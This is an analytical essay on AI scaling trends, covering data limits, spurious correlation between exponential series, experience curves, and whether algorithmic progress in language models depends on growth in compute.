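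The date depends heavily on the number of tokens per parameter. Their chart puts the crossing at about 400 trillion tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to 5×10^28 FLOP. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025, a frontier model would reach that level around May 2028. At 400 tokens per active parameter, a model would need all 400 trillion tokens at only 2.4×10^27 FLOP, which the same trend reaches in the middle of 2026 (author's arithmetic). Any compute spent on reinforcement learning would make both dates later.

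Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock grows by at most 10 per cent a year. Once developers have used all of it, at least one of the old growth rates has to change.

| Developers' response | Parameters | Human text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put all further growth into model size | 4.5x to 5x | 1.0x to 1.1x | 5x |
| Keep 20 tokens of human text per parameter | 1.0x to 1.1x | 1.0x to 1.1x | 1.0x to 1.2x |
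| Keep 20 tokens per parameter, adding synthetic text | 2.2x | 1.0x to 1.1x | 5x |

*Author's calculations, in growth factors a year. The last row leaves out the compute used to generate text.*

Training larger models without more data wastes compute, because a larger model can't reduce the part of the error that comes from too little data. Repeating the data more times wouldn't help for long either, because the estimate of the data stock already includes the benefit of repetition.

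The third depends on the quality of synthetic text, for which Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers. Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably get past the shortage by using synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token.

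## If two quantities grow at the same rate, does one cause the other?

Equal growth rates don't show that one quantity causes the other. Any two quantities that grow exponentially at the same rate stay in a constant ratio, even if they are unrelated. To find out whether one causes the other, an analyst usually needs a period when at least one of them departed from its trend.

### Why any two exponentials fit a power law

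Suppose x grows at a continuous rate g and y at a continuous rate h (each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor):

ln x = ln x₀ + gt and ln y = ln y₀ + ht

Solving the first equation for t and putting the result into the second gives

ln y = constant + (h/g) × ln x

So ln y is a straight line in ln x with slope h/g, which means y follows a power law in x, y = k × x^(h/g). The derivation uses only the two growth rates, so it holds whatever caused them.

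Frontier training compute grows about 5x a year. Suppose a bakery's sales grow 3 per cent a year. Plotting the logarithm of sales against the logarithm of compute gives a perfect straight line with a slope of 0.030/1.609, or 0.018. Someone who read this slope as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one per cent change in another, would conclude that a hundredfold increase in compute raises bakery sales by 9 per cent (author's arithmetic).

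If the growth rates g and h are equal, the slope is 1 and y stays a fixed multiple of x. This follows from the equal rates alone, so it is weaker evidence of a direct link than it appears.

A cause and its effect can also grow at different rates. A developer that follows the Chinchilla rule and increases its compute 5x a year will increase its models' parameters only 2.2x a year. The compute budget determines the model size, yet someone looking for matching growth rates would miss the connection.

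### Nonsense correlations

Statisticians have known for a century that unrelated series can correlate strongly. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual formula, the odds against 46 pairs of unrelated numbers correlating this strongly by chance were many millions to one.

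Yule imagined an enthusiast who would explain both declines by the progress of science, but he thought the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense". He also did not accept time itself as the common cause. He thought the correlation would disappear if one could follow the two quantities for long enough, and that the usual formula was badly wrong for data of this kind.

The formula assumes independent observations, as does the usual confidence interval for a trend line, but this year's death rate is usually close to last year's. Yule illustrated the problem with two waves of the same length, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but it is usually close to +1 or −1 over a short stretch, because each wave is then nearly a straight line.

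He then tested the idea by drawing playing cards and numbered counters at random. He built three kinds of series from the numbers and calculated 600 correlations for each kind, always between unrelated samples of ten values.

| Kind of series | Correlations above 0.8 or below −0.8 |
|---|---|
| Independent random values | 1 per cent |
| Running totals of random values | 12 per cent |
| Series in which successive changes also resemble each other | 58 per cent |

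*Author's percentages from Yule's counts.*

The third kind is the most misleading because a rise tends to follow a rise, so a short sample mostly goes in one direction. AI chip sales behaved similarly in 2023, with several consecutive quarters of fast growth.

Unlike Yule's artificial series, AI series have a built-in upward trend. Suppose two unrelated quantities grow 5x and 2.5x a year, and their yearly values typically scatter around those trends by a factor of two. Over ten years, the correlation between their logarithms would be about 0.96 (author's arithmetic). Two such quantities should therefore be highly correlated even if neither affects the other.

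Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed how often a standard regression finds a false relationship in this kind of data. They simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Each series was 50 values long. The standard test should give a false positive for 5 per cent of such pairs, but it gave one for about three-quarters. An analyst would have to raise the threshold for the t-statistic (the slope divided by its standard error) from about 2 to 11.2 to bring the error rate back down.

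Adding more variables made the problem worse. When Granger and Newbold tried to explain one random walk with five unrelated ones, the test indicated a relationship in 96 per cent of trials, and the average R² was 0.59. An analyst who uses several variables to explain growth in AI compute, such as investment, revenue and the number of researchers, could easily get a good fit even if none of them caused the growth.

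### What ten annual points can show

The simplest remedy is detrending, which means fitting a line to each series, subtracting it and comparing what is left. If x drives y, then y should be above its trend when x is above its own, perhaps after a delay. This works well for quantities that fluctuate around a fixed line. But a random walk doesn't return to any line, so it still makes long swings away from the fitted one. Ten years may contain only two or three such swings, so the swings of two unrelated series can easily line up.

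Granger and Newbold recommend differencing, which means comparing the changes from one year to the next. For quantities in logarithms, the changes are growth rates. Differencing cut the share of trials that showed a false relationship between two random walks from 76 per cent to 8 per cent. It can also change conclusions about real data. They cite a regression of British consumption on the money supply and one type of spending between 1947 and 1962, in which R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the yearly changes (this version of R² includes a penalty for extra variables, so it can fall below zero).

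Differencing reduces false positives, but with only ten annual points it can miss real relationships. Ten points give nine changes, and a correlation across nine pairs of changes has to exceed 0.67 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would miss it about three times in four (author's arithmetic). A delayed effect is even harder to detect, because each year of delay removes another pair.

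Differencing also magnifies measurement errors. If training compute grew 5x in each of two years but an analyst overestimated the middle of the three figures by a factor of two, growth would appear to be 10x and then 2.5x. Errors of that size are common for models whose developers publish little.

Differencing can't detect a connection between two quantities that grow at exactly constant rates, because each quantity changes by the same percentage every year. The steadier the two growth rates are, the less we can learn from their history about whether one quantity causes the other.

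Differencing also discards any long-run link between the levels, which analysts can look for with a cointegration test. Two wandering series are cointegrated if some combination of them keeps returning to a fixed value, as the distance between a dog and its owner does when the dog is on a lead. To test for this, the analyst regresses one series on the other and checks whether the gaps between the data and the fitted line tend to close.

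Ten data points are rarely enough to tell whether the gap between two series is closing or just happens to be small at the end. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) had this problem in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, which used short series on the costs of 51 products and technologies. They did not attempt rigorous cointegration tests, because such tests are unreliable in small samples, but their informal checks mostly suggested that cost and production weren't cointegrated. Even clear evidence of cointegration would not show whether one quantity causes the other or a third factor drives both.

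### Are the rates equal at all?

An analyst should check that two growth rates match before trying to explain why. In *Three Eras*, Sevilla and colleagues compared training compute across fields of AI from 2009 to 2022.

| Field | Systems | Doubling time | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 |
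| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 |

The data show no clear trend for games because the interval is so wide, even though the central estimate of growth is highest for games and nearly the same for language. The doubling time goes to infinity as growth slows towards zero, and it turns negative when compute shrinks, so the interval for the slope is easier to interpret. It runs from zero to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or from no growth to a doubling every 3.3 months.

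Sevilla and colleagues suggest that there were too few systems, that different games may be different fields, or that researchers did not scale up game-playing systems as consistently as other systems. In any of these cases, the match between 4.5 and 4.8 months needs no explanation.

Vision and language make a better comparison. The intervals for their growth rates overlap, and their slopes differ by about 1.6 standard errors, so the rates could be equal, but the data don't establish that they are. If the central estimates are right, compute for language would grow about 32 times as much as compute for vision over ten years (author's arithmetic). Both fields used similar chips, so a shared cause is plausible, but these growth rates add little support for it.

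### Six explanations for a match

If two rates really are close, there are at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| x drives y | A bigger compute budget allows a bigger model | An outside shock to x also moves y |
| y drives x | Revenue pays for more compute | An outside shock to y also moves x |
| A third cause drives both | Denser transistors raise a chip's computation per dollar and per watt | Both respond to the third cause, and changing x alone leaves y where it was |
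| Accounting identity | Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens | The definitions, or the way analysts estimated the figures |
| Selection of examples | An analyst compares many pairs and publishes the closest | Most of the pairs left out don't match |
| Coincidence | Two unrelated doubling times are both about nine months | The rates separate in later data, and no link turns up |

Several causal explanations can be true at once. Compute can raise revenue while revenue pays for compute, and investors' enthusiasm can raise spending on both chips and research into algorithms. The order of events is only weak evidence of which caused which, because people act on expectations. A company that expects revenue to double next year may buy chips this year, so its spending on chips would rise before its revenue even though the expected revenue was the reason for the spending.

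Two quantities can also be related because one was calculated from the other. For example, Epoch AI mostly calculates the computing power of data centres from their electrical power, so a regression of one on the other would mostly recover the chip efficiency it assumed.

Chance matches are common when there are many trends to compare. Suppose ten unrelated quantities have doubling times spread at random between 5 and 20 months, evenly on a logarithmic scale. About six of the 45 possible pairs would have doubling times within 10 per cent of each other (author's arithmetic). A reader who saw only the closest pair, and not the whole list, could easily mistake the match for a discovery.

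### Two laws for falling costs

The best-studied case of two explanations fitting the same trend is the cost of manufactured goods. In 1936, Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an aircraft fell by a constant percentage, about 20 per cent, each time the total number made so far (cumulative production) doubled. Cumulative production is a common measure of a manufacturer's experience, and this relationship is called the experience curve, or Wright's law. The other explanation is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied it to 53 technologies, each with its own rate.

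Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws coincide when production grows exponentially. If c is cost and Z is cumulative production, Wright's law is

ln c = constant + ω × ln Z

where ω is negative. If ln Z rises by r every year, ln c changes by ω × r every year. That is Moore's law with a rate of

μ = ω × r

Suppose cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years. After ten years, production has doubled five times and cost is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, of its starting level. Moore's law with a fall of 10.6 per cent a year gives the same cost in year ten and in every year before it.

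Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions if production grows at a different rate. If cumulative production took four years to double instead of two, Wright's law would put cost at 57 per cent of its starting level after ten years, while Moore's law would still put it at 33 per cent (author's arithmetic). The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a new technology, because buying more of it now would make it cheaper sooner under Wright's law but would not change how fast its cost falls under Moore's law.

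*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws, including these two, on data for 62 technologies. It used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available up to some past date and comparing it with what happened. Wright's law produced the best forecasts. But Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, using similar data, found that the two laws tend to perform about equally well, because cumulative production of many products grows smoothly and exponentially.

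Forecasting comparisons of this kind can't settle the question of cause. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues show that Wright's law should forecast clearly better than Moore's only if the growth of cumulative production varies a lot. It seldom does, because cumulative production is a sum, and one good or bad month hardly changes it. The researchers also gave Wright's law the true future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

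Cause can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. In the special case where experience has no effect at all, cost falls at a rate *a* for other reasons. Demand grows at a rate *d*, plus ε per cent for every one per cent fall in price. A regression of log cost on log cumulative production then finds a slope of

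−a / (d + ε × a)

If *a* is 10 per cent, *d* is 20 per cent and ε is 1, the slope is −1/3. An analyst would report that cost falls 21 per cent with each doubling of production (author's arithmetic, with invented rates). This is almost exactly Wright's result, even though the example assumes that manufacturers learn nothing from experience.

### The wartime test

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer looked for a period when production neither grew exponentially nor depended much on price, and found one in the United States during the Second World War. Military orders depended on battlefield needs. They rose enormously, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production was less closely correlated with time than it is when production grows exponentially.

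Ford's M-20 armoured car went into production in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. This is evidence against the idea that labour per car fell because the rate of output was high. It doesn't show whether labour fell with experience, as in Wright's law, or with time, as in Moore's, because both kept increasing.

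To separate them, Lafond and colleagues pooled many products and fitted the equation

monthly change in ln c = α + β × monthly change in ln Z

The constant α is the part of the change that comes with time, regardless of what the factory makes, and β measures the effect of experience. If Z grew at a constant rate, the second term would also be constant, and the regression couldn't separate it from α. During the war, the growth of Z varied enough to estimate both α and β.

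| Data | Measure of cost | Average fall per month | Share due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Hours of labour per unit | 6.6 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 523 military products | Cost per unit at two dates | 0.8 per cent | 60 per cent |
| War Department contracts | Price indices | 0.8 per cent | 54 per cent |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise calls the proportions "roughly similar". If this is right, neither law fully explains the fall in costs. Extra demand brings costs down faster, but they would also have fallen without it.

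The evidence that both effects exist is stronger than the evidence for the exact split between them. For hours of labour, the 33 per cent comes from a regression on monthly changes. A regression on levels gives a time trend of only about 0.4 per cent a month, or 6 per cent of the total fall (author's arithmetic). Lafond and colleagues prefer the regression on changes, partly because the errors in the regression on levels are strongly correlated from month to month.

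The contract prices are weaker evidence. They cover only seven usable series, and the effect of experience disappears if each series has its own time trend, although the estimates are then too imprecise to rule out the original result. The split between experience and the time trend also depends on how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For aircraft, Lafond and colleagues assumed that earlier production equalled 20 per cent of wartime output. Across all the products, they found that the time trend's share could not exceed about 70 per cent without implausible assumptions about earlier experience.

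Neither part of the split identifies a mechanism. Time isn't a cause, as Yule argued. The time trend covers everything that lowered costs independently of a product's own output, such as knowledge from other industries. "Experience" might mean that workers learned on the job, or that research grew along with production. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product. They also cite a study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant, which found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, contrary to Wright's law.

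The effect of experience varied widely between products, so the even split is an average that may not apply to any particular technology. Wartime factories also mostly made many copies of a fixed design. Much of the improvement in AI chips comes from new designs, and the wartime data can't show how much of that improvement depends on the number of chips already made.

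## Is progress in algorithms driven by growth in computing power?

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and a better one reaches the same result with fewer operations. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson observed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as computer hardware. His post, *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, suggests that faster hardware makes better algorithms possible.

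### Hanson's argument

Hanson quoted studies that divide the total speed-up on a problem into a part due to hardware and a part due to algorithms.

| Problem | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 years | 1,000x (doubling in 18 months) | 43,000x (12 months) |
| Sparse linear equations | 25 years | 10^4 (23 months) | 10^6 (15 months) |
| Motion of many bodies under gravity | 30 years | 10^7 (15 months) | 10^10 (11 months) |

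*Doubling times are the author's calculations.*

In each case, the growth rates for hardware and algorithms are within a factor of two of each other. Hanson found this odd because huge companies develop hardware in large, coordinated projects, while algorithms mostly come from small groups that copy one another and concentrate on their own kind of problem. He thought the two rates probably shared an important cause.

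He considered four possibilities. Both technologies are digital, which lets developers use formal reasoning, but many other digital technologies improve more slowly. Developers in both fields also use software tools, but they give those tools little of the credit. Better algorithms might drive hardware, but that wasn't the explanation he had heard. He preferred the idea that hardware drives algorithms. On this view, researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but can't try most of them until computers are fast enough.

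A few days later he added that hardware could also matter because people may already know an algorithm that is faster only on large problems. Suppose one method takes n² operations on a problem of size n, and another takes 10,000 × n. The first is faster when n is below 10,000, but the second is a hundred times faster when n is a million. Users would switch to the second method as more powerful computers let them solve larger problems, and the switch would look like progress in algorithms even if both methods were decades old.

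If Hanson's explanation is right, algorithms for serial machines, which do one operation after another, should improve more slowly, because serial hardware had stopped improving quickly. Parallel hardware had not, so algorithms for it should keep their old pace until it slows too. He also concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research over algorithm research, and that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains.

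### Are the two rates really alike?

Finding that algorithms and computing power improve at rates within a factor of two of each other is not very surprising. In the earlier example of unrelated doubling times between 5 and 20 months, any two would be that close about three-quarters of the time (author's arithmetic). Hanson's better argument is that both rates are far higher than those of most technologies, but this depends on whether fast-improving algorithms are typical.

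Some of his evidence came from a draft of Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published later in 2013. Grace attributed about half of the improvement in chess programs over four decades to hardware, though the estimates were very noisy, and about half of the improvement in Go programs over three decades. The split was similar for physics simulations, but Grace warned that these were "selected after the fact" because they showed gains from software, so they can't be used to estimate how fast algorithms usually improve.

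Sherry and Thompson (2021) looked at more than 100 families of algorithms. They found that between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items, while many others had stagnated, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Researchers could use the same improving computers for all these families, so faster hardware alone can't be enough to produce better algorithms. It might still be necessary, or it might help only where researchers have promising ideas to try.

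### What happened when serial hardware slowed

Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, so there has been time to check Hanson's prediction about serial algorithms. Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule, is a suitable case. Ho and colleagues summarise studies of how much faster its solvers have become. Bixby (2012) reported that better algorithms made solvers over 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7x a year. Koch and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 and found that algorithms had made them 9 times faster and hardware 20 times, or 1.12x and 1.17x a year (author's arithmetic).

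Algorithms and hardware both slowed down, as Hanson expected, but researchers may have used up the easiest improvements by the mid-1990s. Algorithms also improved faster on a harder version of the problem, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. They gained 50x on that version, more than hardware did. Ho and colleagues stress that algorithms kept advancing while hardware stalled, and that many problems that solvers once couldn't finish in a day now take a minute or two.

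Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested this more directly by running old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Solvers from 2019 running on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers running on hardware from 2019. The new algorithms therefore didn't need new computers to be useful, which counts against Hanson's later suggestion in this case. Researchers may still have needed faster computers to discover them.

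### Compute and date rise together

For language models, it is much harder to measure progress in algorithms at all. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's error from its parameters and training data, and let each parameter and token count for more the later a model appeared. For data, this gives

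effective data = D × e^(β′t)

where t is the publication date and β′ is the rate at which models get more out of each token. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to algorithmic efficiency growing 2.7x a year.

Whether algorithms improve at close to the rate of hardware depends on which hardware trend one chooses. Frontier training compute grows 5x a year, a continuous growth rate about 1.6 times that of algorithms, but most of its growth comes from spending. Price-performance, which is closer to what Hanson meant by hardware, grows at most 1.5x a year. By that measure, algorithms improve about two and a half times as fast as hardware (author's arithmetic), which is outside Hanson's range.

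The estimate is uncertain because later models also used more compute. Suppose performance P depends on compute C and date t:

P = a × ln C + b × t

Here *a* is the effect of compute and *b* that of better algorithms. A year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as raising ln C by b/a, so b/a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows at a constant rate, the data show only the combined effect of compute and algorithms, just as steady growth in production makes it impossible to separate the effect of experience on costs from that of time.

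Only models that lie off the compute trend can separate the two effects. Small models published late and large ones published early are the most informative. Statisticians express the loss of precision as a variance inflation factor:

1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² comes from a fit of log compute against date. The factor is the variance of the estimated effect of date, divided by the variance it would have if compute and date were unrelated. For the models from 2010 to 2022 in *Three Eras*, R² was 0.70, which gives a factor of 3.3. At an R² of 0.95, the factor is 20, and the standard error is about 4.5 times as large as it would be if compute and date were unrelated. Keeping only frontier models would make the estimate of algorithmic progress much less precise, because their compute follows date more closely.

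Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers introduced larger models and better algorithms at the same time. Extending their rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but they never observe a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also found that the combined effect of date on parameters and data was statistically significant, but the separate effects were not.

### Developers choose how much to scale

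More data would narrow the interval but might not bring the estimate closer to the truth. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that the model assumes every developer has equally good algorithms at a given date. In practice some are ahead, and they decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests.

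A correlation between the quality of developers' algorithms and the amount of data they use can bias estimates of algorithmic progress in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' contribution to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer with good algorithms might be able to beat its rivals without much data. If that is the usual pattern, the fit underestimates the value of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

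Whitfill simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, and set the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on an assumption about how much developers differ, and Whitfill advises against taking their exact size too seriously.

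Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is too high. They put the exponent β, which measures how quickly more data reduces error, at 0.04, but experiments that hold the algorithm fixed find about 0.37. The rate is calculated by dividing by β, so a smaller β gives a faster rate. Whitfill tentatively concludes that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate about ninefold.

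That correction is probably much too large. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold (author's arithmetic). Yet Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. Ho and colleagues explain their low exponent differently, saying that most of their models fall in a range of compute where high and low exponents are hard to tell apart. Whitfill also accepts that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

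### Small models show small gains

Whitfill recommends experiments to avoid selection bias, since the researcher then decides how much compute each algorithm gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which they have since revised. They began with ablations, in which a researcher removes one improvement from a model and measures how much extra compute it then needs to reach the same error. Their model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

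| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer (pre-RMSNorm) | Rescaling after each layer | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05x |

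Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. At this scale the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains had predicted 21.7 times less. They suggest that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so putting a single old part into it harms performance more than that part did in its original model.

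Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models. Published estimates put the gains at about 2x from mixture-of-experts designs, 3x from better data and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these gains included, the total is only 76x, 290 times less than 22,000x.

### How growing compute can look like better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues think much of the gap exists because some improvements save more compute in larger models. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. One set of Transformers had modern components and another had versions from around 2017. For each design, they fitted

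error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the older Transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones. The improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly affected the exponent, so they save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was different. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows that the older Transformer's advantage grows as

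C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) = C^0.33

where C is the Transformer's compute. Ten times as much compute therefore roughly doubles the advantage.

If developers keep training the same kind of Transformer and increase its compute 4.1x a year, the trend for notable models, its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6x a year (author's arithmetic). Gundlach and colleagues get 63 per cent a year for a similar sequence of models. The growth is steady only because compute grows steadily. It looks like a stream of discoveries, although nobody has to invent anything after the first year.

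The apparent rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. The models in that sequence have a mixture-of-experts design, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as saving a constant 2x over dense Transformers, so their efficiency relative to dense Transformers doesn't grow. Someone could therefore measure rapid progress against an old baseline for years without any improvement over current models.

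The switch from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule is another improvement that depends on scale. Kaplan's rule puts too much of the budget into parameters, and the resulting waste grows in very large models. The table gives the estimated gains at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the compute that Gundlach and colleagues use for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of total* |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72 per cent |
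| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16 per cent |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6x | 12 per cent |
| Total | about 3,360x | |

*On a logarithmic scale; the last two shares are the author's calculations.*

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total, but this doesn't mean that growth in compute produced that share of the progress. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms was about 20x, or 37 per cent of the 2023 total on the same logarithmic scale. The other 63 per cent appeared only with larger training runs (author's arithmetic). Even that part needed both the Transformer and the compute, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

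### How far the result depends on extrapolation

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments took roughly 2×10^17 FLOP to train, by the 6ND formula. The 2023 estimate is for a model trained with about 65,000 times as much compute (author's arithmetic). A small inaccuracy in the exponents can greatly change an estimate extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues held the error measured at 10^16 FLOP constant and changed the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

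The confidence intervals on the exponents are much narrower, at most ±0.001, but they cover only the scatter around each fitted line. Uneven tuning is a bigger worry, because researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers and never made a comparable effort with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better, in which case part of the measured gap between exponents reflects how much work people put into each design.

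Their reconstruction also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before they followed Chinchilla's. The developers of GPT-3 and PaLM roughly did, using fewer than two training tokens per parameter, but it is unclear what many others did.

Other research on exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech, and two other studies in which changes of architecture or optimiser made little difference to the exponent. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP (interval 3.3 to 45.7) and 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP. But their model gives both designs the same exponents, so the estimates could hardly have differed much between scales. When they let the exponents vary, the fit was about as good, so their historical data can't show whether the exponents differ.

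### Progress towards a fixed target

If algorithms had improved mainly for large models, the compute needed to match an old, weak model should have fallen slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5x a year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues estimated and much faster than the 1.3x a year implied by a 20-fold gain over eleven years (author's arithmetic).

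This is the best evidence that algorithms can improve quickly without larger training runs. It doesn't directly contradict Gundlach and colleagues, whose study ends in 2023 and whose models were all smaller than the smallest GPT-2. Training time can also fall without any reduction in FLOP, because software makes better use of the chips. And the people who found these savings may have needed many experiments on fast hardware, as Hanson's theory would suggest.

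In image recognition, the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives halving times for the required compute of 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, 6.7 months at 80 per cent and 5.4 months at 84 per cent. Faster progress at higher accuracy is consistent with newer algorithms working best at large scale. At 88 per cent, however, the halving time drops to 0.67 months, or progress of about 250,000x a year (author's arithmetic), which no field could sustain. That estimate probably rests on a short period and few models, because models reach the hardest targets only at the end of the data.

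A newer method avoids much of the overlap between compute and date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score. It then estimated the effect of compute, *k*, by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which used the same algorithms and data. Any remaining improvement between families could be credited to better algorithms.

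| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x |

With the average *k*, algorithmic efficiency grows about 6x a year, more than twice the earlier rate. But the full range across the three families is 1x to 50x a year, partly because each contains only four models. The rate is so sensitive because *k* appears in the exponent:

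yearly gain = e^(Δb/k)

where Δb is the yearly rise in capability at fixed compute. A smaller *k* means that compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms must explain more. The researchers assumed that efficiency grows at the same rate at every scale because they did not have enough data to test it. The newest estimate therefore leaves the central claim of Gundlach and colleagues open.

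### What if compute stopped growing?

Cunningham and colleagues consider the claim that progress depends on scale "conclusively" established. That seems too strong when it rests so much on extrapolation from small models. But they also offer a useful way to think about what it would imply. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T to get capability. An extreme version of scale-dependence would instead be

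capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Further improvements to A add nothing until T rises. If the real world were anything like this, limits on electricity or chips would also slow the gains from better algorithms. AI systems that took over AI research would face the same limits.

However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because they expected to have more compute. They had little reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs, or for methods that would need far more compute than anyone could afford. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for ways to get more out of a fixed amount, as some academic groups already do. On this view, compute has influenced which kinds of algorithms researchers discover more than how fast they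 discover them.

Hanson's theory instead predicts that slower hardware growth would slow progress in algorithms by a comparable amount. It is hard to tell from past data which prediction is right, because the inputs to research have grown together. For a rough calibration of their model, Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of research labour, compute for experiments and algorithmic efficiency all at about 3x a year. Efficiency and experimental compute could be growing at the same rate because experiments drive discovery, but the figures fit equally well if researchers drive it and companies buy more chips for them as they hire. The figure for experimental compute is also borrowed from Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the world's total AI computing capacity, which has since slowed.

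Hanson's theory is weak as a general explanation of algorithmic progress, because too many algorithms stagnated while hardware improved. It fits neural networks better, since they run on parallel chips and improved quickly after he wrote, as he predicted parallel algorithms would. His later suggestion is also close to Gundlach and colleagues' finding that larger computers make some algorithms more valuable. But researchers had to invent the Transformer first, and nobody has shown that faster computers led them to do so. A company could test that part of the theory by randomly assigning similar research teams different amounts of compute for experiments and comparing what they discover.

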